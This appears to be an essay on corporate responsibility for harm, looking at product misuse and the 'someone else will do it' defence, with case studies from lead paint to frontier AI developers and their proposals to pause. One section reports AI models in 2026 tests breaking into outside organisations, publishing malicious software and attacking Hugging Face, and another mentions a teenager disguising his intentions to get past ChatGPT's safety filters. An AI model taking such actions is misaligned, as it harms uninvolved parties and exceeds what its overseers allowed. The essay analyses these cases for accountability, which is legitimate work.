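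Landlords who let paint peel shared the blame. The industry had also adopted a voluntary limit of 1% lead in interior paint in 1955, so by then the danger came mostly from old paint. But all paint flakes eventually, and toddlers put things in their mouths, which isn't misuse. A tenant couldn't watch a child every minute or safely strip the walls herself. Manufacturers had been able to use zinc pigments instead of lead since the nineteenth century.

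American courts have disagreed about the companies' responsibility. In 2008 Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a verdict against three of them because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order against three companies because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing the danger. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The California court had the better approach, since the companies did control their advertising.

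### The driver and the steering column

Until the mid-1960s American carmakers mostly supported driver education, stricter policing and better roads as the way to cut road deaths. Drivers cause most crashes, but a driver who crashes through carelessness may die because a rigid steering column hits him in the chest.

In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court accepted that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if its maker can foresee them. Two years later another appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors*, where a head-on crash had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The court held that because collisions are a predictable part of driving, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, though it need not make a car crash-proof. Since 1968, federal rules have required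 steering columns that give way in a crash. These columns protect drivers without requiring them to be more careful, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later estimated that they cut a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by about 12%.

### The best case for shielding gunmakers

In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gunmakers and dealers over the criminal misuse of guns. The exceptions include suits against firms that knowingly break gun sales laws and suits over some design defects. But in a design suit, if the gun was fired in a deliberate act that was also a crime, the court must treat that act as the sole legal cause of the injury. This rule writes Hart and Honoré's principle into law without the exception for foreseeable crimes.

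The gun industry's legal shield has a serious defence. No engineer knows how to build a gun that can stop a burglar but can't kill a shopkeeper. Guns are legal, the Constitution protects the right to own them, and manufacturers sell mainly through licensed dealers who must run background checks. Around the end of the 1990s, more than 30 cities and counties sued the industry. Even unsuccessful suits were expensive to fight, and a few large verdicts could have imposed nationwide gun controls that legislators had refused to pass.

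This is a good argument against making gunmakers pay for every murder, but the law protects them from more than that. In 2001 a 13-year-old boy in Illinois took the magazine out of his father's Beretta pistol, thought this had unloaded it, and shot and killed his friend Josh Adames. The boy's mistake was common, and Beretta could have fitted a device that stops a pistol firing without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the federal law blocked the Adames family's claim, because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and his act was an offence, although he had meant no harm.

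The defence is also weak for a manufacturer that supplies careless dealers. In 2000 the federal firearms bureau reported that 1.2% of dealers had sold 57% of the crime guns it had traced to dealers still in business. Some of those dealers had many traces only because they sold a lot of guns, but a manufacturer could investigate them and stop supplying the careless ones without affecting honest buyers.

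### What makes a maker answerable

A maker with a million customers can often estimate how many will misuse its product, though it seldom knows which ones. Doctors knew that some parents would leave pill bottles open every year, even if they could not say who. Since 1974, American law has required child-resistant caps on most prescription drugs taken by mouth. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the federal consumer safety agency, estimated in 1996 that the caps had cut young children's death rate from these drugs by about 45%. The caps cost very little and were worth fitting whether or not the parents were to blame.

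Whether a firm profits from misuse matters because it affects what the firm wants to know. A drug company loses no sales when a child can't open a bottle, but if addicts account for a fifth of its sales, a successful campaign against misuse would cost it that revenue. This gives it a motive to condemn misusers in public and keep supplying them. The argument is also weaker when the victims are third parties. A firm can tell a man who fell after misusing its ladder that he should have read the instructions, but it can't say that to a passer-by who was hurt when he fell.

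Blaming the misuser is usually right when misuse is rare and hard to predict, earns the maker nothing, and could be prevented only by ruining the product for everyone else. For example, a maker of kitchen knives can blame a stabbing on the attacker.

### More than one person can be fully to blame

Sackler called abusers "the culprits and the problem", as though blaming them left less blame for Purdue. But each person's blame depends on what he knew and what he could have done. If a night watchman takes a bribe to leave a warehouse unlocked, the thieves' guilt doesn't reduce his, though they are as guilty as if they had picked the lock.

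Compensation is different because there is only one loss to pay for. When a jury assigns a careless skater 30% of the fault, it decides how to split that loss between the skater and the rink's owner. The split may be fair, but it does not mean that the owner behaved 30% better than if the skater had been careful. Similarly, a manufacturer may be right that most crashes are the driver's fault and still have built a needlessly deadly car.

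### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

OpenAI answered in November that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The company argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past its safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's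 Death by Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI's best point is about causation. If Adam had been at risk for years and ChatGPT kept urging him to get help, he might have died even without it. A court can judge that only from the whole record, and OpenAI has filed the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI's appeal to its terms is much weaker. A suicidal 16-year-old is hardly the free and informed agent that Hart and Honoré had in mind. OpenAI's policies also prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, which implies it could foresee that use. In October 2025, a month before it filed its answer, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

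The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. He objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was built to work. The family says OpenAI released the model he used, GPT-4o, despite concerns that it flattered users and was unsafe. They also allege that the company's own systems had registered Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times. If that is true, OpenAI could have detected the danger before he died.

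It is harder to say how OpenAI should have responded than how to fix a steering column. A chatbot that refused to talk about suicide might leave people who had told nobody else without help. But a company can also alert someone. In September 2025, after the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that could notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, so at least one such measure was feasible.

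No jury has yet had to choose between these accounts. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The courts must also decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that they have usually treated software as a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. On 1 December 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Eight state attorneys general had also filed separate suits against the company in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits to the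 states' earlier claims against Meta.

### Victims who never used ChatGPT

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Lawyers in a suit over the deaths allege that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis. Soelberg may have accepted the chatbot's terms of use, but his mother was not the user.

OpenAI is contesting similar claims from the victims of two mass shootings. In November 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 attack at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). In the other case, over a shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

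California's highest court recognised a therapist's duty to protect potential victims in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did so. OpenAI can fairly say that its position is different. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats. A company that reported every violent conversation among hundreds of millions of users would report many harmless people, such as novelists, to the police, and people in trouble might stop confiding in the chatbot. Those are good reasons not to report users based on an automatic filter alone, but they would not excuse a company for failing to report a user after its staff had read his messages and concluded that he was about to kill someone.

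### When nobody misused anything

In all of these cases a person misused the product or was careless with it, but in several incidents in 2026 the model itself took the harmful action. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also broke into outside companies during tests, and one developer blamed its testing partner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

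A testing partner may deserve blame if it promised a sealed network and carelessly left an internet connection open. But that mistake is foreseeable, and testers seal the network because they expect the model to attack things. The developer chose the partner and supplied the model. It could have checked the network before the test, watched the traffic and kept a way to stop the run. The companies the model attacked had no part in the test, so they have a complaint against both the developer and the partner.

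Blame also depends on what the model had reason to believe. If the testers told it that every target was simulated, and nothing suggested otherwise, its attack was mainly their mistake. If it had good evidence that a target was real and carried on, the open connection explains only how it reached the target, and the developer would have to look in the model's training for the reason it attacked.

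To blame the model under Hart and Honoré's principle, the developer would have to claim that the model acted freely, which is awkward for a company that sells it as a tool for following instructions. Even if the claim were true, it would not help much. Employers must pay for many of the wrongs their staff commit at work, even though the staff are free adults, and a developer shapes a model's character far more than an employer shapes an employee's. A model also has no money to compensate anyone.

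## "If we stop, someone else will do it"

A firm may accept that its product causes harm and that it can't blame anyone else, but argue that stopping would help nobody because another firm would cause the same harm. This no-difference argument assumes that an act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the argument were sound, it would permit any wrong that enough other people were willing to commit, and each one's defence would improve as their number grew. A firm that expects its replacement to do greater harm is making the worse-actor argument, which also needs evidence about the replacement.

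### "France will take it up"

In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than the ships of any other country. When William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the trade in May 1789, he answered the objection that France would take it over. He called the objection weak and absurd, though he admitted that many people gave it great weight. By the same reasoning, he said, Britons could "rob, murder, and commit any crime" that somebody else would have committed. He also thought France was too enlightened to take up the trade just as Britain gave it up.

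The prime minister, William Pitt, gave a different reply in April 1792. He argued that if every country waited for all the others to agree, the trade would never end, and that other countries could point to Britain as their reason for continuing. Wilberforce's comparison with murder holds even if France was certain to replace every British ship, whereas Pitt denied that other countries would behave the same whatever Britain did.

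Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, but for decades afterwards its defenders seemed to have been right that others would carry it on. SlaveVoyages, a database of slaving expeditions, estimates that ships of all nations took about 80,000 people a year from Africa between 1776 and 1800, more than a third of them on British ships. Between 1826 and 1850, the yearly figure was still about 71,000.

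France did not fill most of the gap, though. It had lost its richest slave colony in the Haitian revolution, and the war with Britain had stopped most of its slave ships. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried most of the later captives to Brazil and Cuba. Planters there wanted more workers for sugar and coffee, so some of those voyages would have taken place even without the British ban. The ban also made it illegal for anyone, including foreign traders, to bring new captives to Britain's own colonies.

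Britain did change what other countries did, as Pitt had hoped, but mostly by paying and threatening them. It gave Spain £400,000 in return for a treaty against the slave trade, and its navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850, shortly before Brazil suppressed the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. A company that stops selling something can't force its competitors to stop, but it can support laws that would.

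### Stolen beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that Glover thought people often say "no difference" when they mean a small one. For example, a donor who can't end a famine may still save one person's life.

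In Glover's best-known case, a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one plate, each has obviously stolen someone's lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager could notice what any one bandit had taken, but all of them go just as hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for an equal share of the harm. Together they stole 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for a hundred, which is one villager's lunch.

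This is a good reply to a firm that calls its contribution too small to matter, but it works less well against the no-difference argument. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, staying at home doesn't save a single bean. We can still assign each bandit who took part a share of the theft, but that share doesn't show what refusing would achieve.

Glover also considered the question "What if everyone did it?" but was not persuaded by it, because the answer depends on how we describe "it". The same act could be described as telling a lie or as telling a lie to prevent a murder. A firm could describe its act as doing only what others would do anyway, and say that everyone is permitted to do that. Glover was more interested in what he called spirals, where one person's act changes what others do, as when voters desert a party because it has been losing voters. Pitt feared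 a spiral of this sort, with each country's slave trade encouraging the next.

### Tear gas for Hong Kong

In September 2014, Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, said that where the gas came from was "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument.

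Christensen's first objections are practical. A government can't know that a sale will make no difference unless it knows that other suppliers would offer the same weapons in the same quantity, at the same time and price. If Britain sells more cheaply, the regime has money left over for more weapons. Buyers also usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over another, so he thinks we should presume that a sale makes a difference until somebody shows otherwise. When Britain licensed unlimited sales of tear gas and other riot equipment to Hong Kong in 2015, it didn't know how much firms would sell, so it couldn't know that the sales would be harmless.

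Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would refuse a sale that made things worse from those who would sell anyway. For the second group, the inconsequence argument is a rationalization even if it is true.

He then argues that arms sales can add harm even if other sellers would supply all the same weapons. A government that offers weapons to a brutal regime appears to tell the regime's victims that their interests hardly count. Several countries can make offers for an order that only one can fill, so each offer adds an insult even when the weapons would have arrived anyway. Christensen makes the same point about invitations to arms fairs in a shorter version, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*.

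I doubt the insult is the main thing wrong with such sales. A protester choking on tear gas has a worse complaint than Britain's offer to supply it, and someone who never hears of the offer can't feel insulted by it. Christensen accepts that enough good from a sale would outweigh the insult. He also sketches the objection that the seller exploits the victims' misfortune for profit, but leaves it aside because he wants a reply that people who judge acts only by their results can accept.

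### Are bad consequences enough?

Many people think the no-difference argument fails on consequences alone. An extra seller usually lowers the price, so customers buy more, and it may also make the trade look respectable. So when a firm leaves a market, its rivals seldom replace all of its sales, and some of the harm disappears.

This claim is often true, and it should be the first thing to check, but it doesn't always hold because it depends on the market. If a police force wants exactly 1,000 canisters of tear gas, and ten suppliers offer them at the same price, one supplier's refusal prevents nothing. Someone who considered only the material results would then have no objection to the sale, and would have to recommend it if the seller gave the profits to a hospital.

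In a case that Christensen takes from the philosopher Victor Tadros, a soldier is about to kill a villager. The soldier offers a traveller named Jim some jellybeans, which would otherwise go to waste, to do the killing instead. The villager dies either way, and Jim would enjoy the jellybeans, but it would surely be wrong for him to accept.

Tadros adapted the case from Bernard Williams, who imagined that the soldier would kill twenty villagers unless Jim killed one of them. Many people who would condemn a killing for jellybeans think Jim may kill one villager to save the other nineteen. They would not let him save the villagers by killing someone from another village who was in no danger. So it matters that the victim would have died anyway, but only because Jim also has a strong reason to act. Most firms that use the no-difference argument would lose money by stopping, which is closer to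 losing the jellybeans than to losing nineteen lives.

### Five firms and 900 missing deaths

Suppose five firms sell a product that kills 1,000 people a year, and each firm's sales cause 200 of the deaths. Each firm thinks there is a 90% chance that its rivals would take over all its sales if it left the market.

| | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Caused by one firm's product | 200 |
| Deaths one firm expects to prevent by leaving (10% of 200) | 20 |
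| The five firms' expectations added together | 100 |
| Actual deaths | 1,000 |

Together the firms cause 1,000 deaths, but each counts itself responsible for only a tenth of the deaths from its own product. That leaves 900 deaths for which no firm takes responsibility.

Each of the five firms may have correctly estimated what would happen if it left and the other four stayed. But if all five left together and no new firm entered, nobody would replace them. The mistake is to judge a firm's share of the blame by what would change if only that firm left. Derek Parfit gave a simpler example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman's shot changes the outcome, but together they murder him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

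Even taken only as a forecast, the argument leaves the firm with 20 deaths a year to account for. If it valued each death at $10 million, it would have to count $200 million a year against staying in business. It should also discount the good it does. If its rivals would make the same medicine, they would cure the same patients, so the firm cannot count only a tenth of the deaths and still claim all the cures.

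When a catastrophe would be large enough, a developer that leaves can prevent a large amount of expected harm even if another would probably replace it. Imagine that five AI developers contribute equally to a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, so each adds two percentage points. If there is a one in ten chance that a developer's contribution would disappear when it left, leaving cuts the risk by an average of 0.2 percentage points, which is 16 million expected deaths. The 10% risk is invented, but a developer that takes such risks seriously can't dismiss them by saying that someone would probably replace it.

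### Replacement that is partial or late

If a leading firm stops, a rival that is six months behind will not replace it immediately, and the delay may be valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, and one company could not delay AI that long alone, but a shorter delay would still have some value.

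A leading developer also speeds up its rivals. They copy its methods and hurry to match its products, and investors who see it succeed put money into the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the good influence of a careful leader makes up for this, so his argument relies on Anthropic's stewardship rather than on the claim that the company makes no difference.

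Companies tend to describe themselves differently to investors than to the public. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive deplored, while preparing to sell shares on the prospect of a $30 trillion market. A developer that tells investors its models are far better than anyone else's can't easily tell the public that rivals would soon replace them.

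### A prediction that comes true because everyone believes it

If each firm continues because it expects the others to, they will all continue, and each can then point to the others as proof that it was right. That evidence may be accurate, but it only shows how firms behave when they all accept the argument, not what they would do if they could trust one another.

Suppose each of five developers would prefer to stop if the other four stopped too. If one of them thinks each rival is 80% likely to stop, and the rivals decide independently, it should put the chance that all four will stop at 0.8⁴, or 41%. To be 90% sure that all four will stop, it would have to be about 97% sure of each. So all five might keep going even though each would prefer that they all stop.

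Companies that would stop if their rivals did mainly need a way to check on one another. If each would rather continue even when its rivals had stopped, they also need a penalty for cheating. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that makes a similar distinction. In its "Trust" case, each player would like to pause but fears that the other will take advantage. In "Preemption", both race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other player sprints to overtake it. An executive who says "we would stop if they did" is claiming to be in the "Trust" case, and should therefore want inspectors.

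### When replacement is certain

Even if replacement were immediate, complete and certain, so that stopping would save nobody, the firm would still have caused the harm. A man who shoots a hostage a minute before a bomb would have killed her is still guilty of murder.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz argues that people who knowingly join in a common project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part changed nothing. His argument fits a firm's employees better than it fits a group of rival firms, because competitors share no plan and each would be glad to see the others fail. But a firm can be responsible for the harm its own product does without sharing a plan with anyone.

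The usual objection is that a person who refuses in these circumstances protects only his own conscience. This has some force, because if the scientist offered the chemical weapons job could take it and slow the work down, his refusal might even lead to deaths. But if he would do the job as well as the next applicant, taking it helps only him, so he can't complain that refusing is self-indulgent. The no-difference argument is also needed only when the work would otherwise be wrong, so a developer that can show its benefits justify its risks doesn't need it.

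### What AI developers say about stopping alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two of the signatories, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, have more influence over that pace than most people.

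A month earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic said that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish "much less", because it would change who was in front without giving society a way to decide what to do next. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic admitted that compliance would be hard to check, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

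This is a more careful claim than the slave trade's defenders made, because Anthropic said that stopping alone would achieve less, not that it would achieve nothing. It was also describing a public good that one company can't supply. But the company didn't try to estimate how much less stopping alone would achieve.

Critics doubted that the offer would ever require Anthropic to give anything up. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reported complaints that the offer placed the burden on the whole industry, while Anthropic had been shipping updates about every two weeks since January. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued that governments would not trust one another enough to stop, and that nobody could enforce a pause against a large country. If that is right, Anthropic had promised to stop only under conditions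 that would never arise.

### "We must pace the frontier"

Amodei went further on 12 September, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The slowdown he called for in his September essay would not halt training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
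2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that this step binds Anthropic, while the other two also bind its competitors. The newspaper finds the first more credible because Anthropic gives up money and secrecy to take it. That is a fair test of sincerity, though a company that believed its rivals were the obstacle would naturally ask for rules that covered them too.

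Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. He linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body.

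Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This concession is much smaller than it sounds, because keeping new models from customers would not stop companies from using them internally to build still more capable ones, which is one of Amodei's main fears.

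According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay a model. He may be wrong about the danger, but he did not argue that stopping is pointless because someone else would continue. His answer does make stopping harder for companies that will stop only if everyone else does.

### Does asking for coordination answer the charge?

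A Liverpool merchant in 1792 could have petitioned Parliament to ban the slave trade for everyone, but kept sending out slave ships until it did. He would have behaved better than the real Liverpool merchants, who petitioned against abolition. If his petition had succeeded, it would have done far more good than his quitting the trade. But the people chained in his ships would still have had a complaint against him, and the petition would not have answered it.

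Asking for coordination is therefore good evidence that a developer believes its own argument, but it doesn't by itself justify what the developer does in the meantime. How much the request counts depends on what else the developer does. A developer that really regretted the race would say exactly which rivals had to stop and what proof it would accept. It would also support laws that bound it as tightly as anyone else, and take whatever steps it could manage alone.

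By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed but improving. It never defined "at or near the frontier" in its June offer, so a single holdout could release it from the promise. A graded offer, such as a promise to delay the next model by a month if two named rivals did the same, would be harder to escape. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed a training run by at least six weeks, which shows that a leading company can slow down a little on its own.

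Under its new rules, Anthropic still commits to less on its own than it wants required of the whole industry. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is defensible if a longer wait by Anthropic alone would let a rival take the lead. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing its estimates of how much each extra week would set the company back and how much safety would improve.

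The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises another objection, that expensive rules would crush small companies and protect large ones like Anthropic. This could happen, and established firms often benefit from regulation. But the objection is about how to write the rules. Legislators could apply them only to developers that spend enormous sums on training, which would exempt most small companies.

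### What antitrust law allows

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn some kinds outright, including naked agreements to limit output. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models might count as one of these.

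He applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test each model for dangerous capabilities, and if one fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
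| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate |
| The developers sign a formal agreement with one another | High |

The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help prove that the companies made an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers claimed that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

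Companies have legally safer options. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own development schedule. If Congress required every developer to stop at certain danger thresholds, compliance would not be a conspiracy, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that joint efforts to influence legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute.

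*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for special treatment under antitrust law "a ruse", and Felstead himself opposes a general exemption. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman said the day after he endorsed the essay that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. He was right about the steps a company can take alone. Antitrust law may explain why developers haven't agreed to slow down together, but it has never required any of them to train its next model as soon as possible.

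## "A responsible firm should lead"

A firm may defend dangerous work by arguing that somebody else will do it if the firm stops, that the replacement would do it more harmfully, and that the firm can prevent this by doing the work itself. Firms that use this worse-actor argument often add a stewardship claim, that they should lead the industry because they are more responsible than their rivals.

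The no-difference argument shows at most that a firm does no extra harm. If the worse-actor argument is sound, the firm prevents harm by taking part, and leaving might even be wrong. That is a better reason to stay, but without some limit the argument would also justify atrocities by anyone who promised to commit them slightly less brutally than someone else would.

### George and the keener chemist

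In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to accept. He objected that this undermines George's integrity by treating his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

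Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, doubts that integrity requires George to refuse, since George is also committed to his family and to a world with fewer such weapons. If his refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, it would be absurd to say that this had no bearing on his choice. It would also be absurd to say that a commander must lead a massacre of 1,000 villagers because his deputy would otherwise kill the same people and break somebody else's finger. Wisor concludes that a wrong act can become permissible when a worse actor would do much more harm. It may even become a duty, though nobody can have a duty to do the most terrible things. Even when the act is permissible or required, it remains objectionable, so whoever does it takes on extra responsibilities.

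Wisor does not say how much worse the other actor has to be. This is a serious gap, because most firms will think their rivals are bad enough.

### Talisman leaves Sudan

Talisman, a Canadian oil company, owned a quarter of an oil venture in Sudan, whose government spent the revenue on a civil war that killed or displaced millions. After a long campaign by human rights groups, Talisman sold its share in 2003 to ONGC, India's state oil company. Wisor argues that ONGC cared less about criticism and was less likely to follow good practice on security, labour and the environment. Canada's government, which had pressed Sudan over human rights, lost influence to India's, which was unlikely to raise the subject.

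Those were reasonable predictions, but Wisor gives no evidence of what happened to Sudanese people after the sale. Talisman's presence had not achieved much. In 2000 a mission sent by the Canadian government reported that military aircraft had been flying from the oilfield's airstrip. The war in the south ended with a peace agreement in January 2005, less than two years after the sale, so it would be hard to show that the change of owner caused deaths. The worst harm came from the oil money that went to the army, which received it whoever owned Talisman's share.

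Campaigners against apartheid in the 1980s had less reason to worry about worse companies replacing those that left, because most of the big investors in South Africa came from a few countries. Nearly 200 American companies left. Wisor thinks campaigners could hardly repeat this today, when companies from China, India, Malaysia or the Gulf can take over from Western ones.

### When taking part helps

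Let *H*₁ be the harm the firm does if it takes part, and *H*₂ the harm a rival would do in its place. Let *r* be the probability that the rival does take its place, and *a* the extra harm the firm causes by speeding up the whole industry. If the firm takes part, the expected harm is *H*₁ + *a*. If it stays out, the expected harm is *r* × *H*₂. So taking part helps only if

*r* × *H*₂ > *H*₁ + *a*.

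If *H*₁ is 8, *H*₂ is 10 and *a* is zero, *r* must exceed 0.8, so a firm only a fifth less harmful than its rival has to be more than 80% sure that the rival would replace it. The table shows how sure other firms would have to be when the rival's harm is 10.

| Firm's own harm | No speeding up | Speeding up adds 1 | Speeding up adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 90% | Never helps |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
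| 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A firm that is only slightly better than its rivals therefore has a weak case, which even a small effect on the industry's speed can defeat. In the no-difference argument, *H*₁ equals *H*₂, *r* is 1 and *a* is zero, so the two sides are equal.

The condition assumes that there is only one place to fill, like George's job. Wisor limits his argument to such cases and sets aside those in which each newcomer adds to the harm, as extra arms dealers may add to the weapons in a war. New frontier AI developers mostly join the existing ones rather than replace them, since Google and Meta keep developing models when Anthropic trains one.

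Suppose two careless developers each cause 10 units of harm. A careful developer joins them, causes 8, and takes 30% of their business, which cuts their combined harm from 20 to 14. The total rises to 22, so the new developer has increased harm even though it is the safest of the three. To bring the total back to 20, it would also have to cut the harm from its rivals' remaining business by about 14%, through its example, its research or the laws it helped to pass. If it also sped up the industry enough to add one more unit of harm, the required cut would be about 21%. Taking customers from careless rivals may do even less to prevent a catastrophe, because one careless developer could be enough to cause it.

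### Uncertain rivals and convenient ones

Wisor argues that a firm should consider who would replace it and how they would behave, even though nobody can know for certain. All consequences are uncertain, he says, and we should give unlikely ones less weight instead of none. In his example, the United States wants to stop supporting an abusive government but sees a 40% chance that another backer would step in and abandon promising peace talks. The resulting decades of further war would be bad enough to matter even at 40%.

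That is a good reply, and multiplying by *r* gives the rival's harm the right weight. But a firm that chooses its own values for *r* and *H*₂ has a motive to set both too high. Outsiders should at least be able to see its estimates.

Another objection is that a firm benefits from having a worse rival if that rival's existence justifies what the firm does. An arms exporter might even encourage other exporters to enter the market. Wisor answers that people already use this excuse, and that the duties he attaches to it should make worse actors rarer over time. He may be too optimistic, because the argument also gives people a reason to start new firms. A founder who thinks the existing developers are careless can start a better one, and the next founder may distrust that one too.

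### What the better actor owes

Wisor gives anyone who relies on the argument four duties:

- integrity: do the work reluctantly, and don't make a habit of it;
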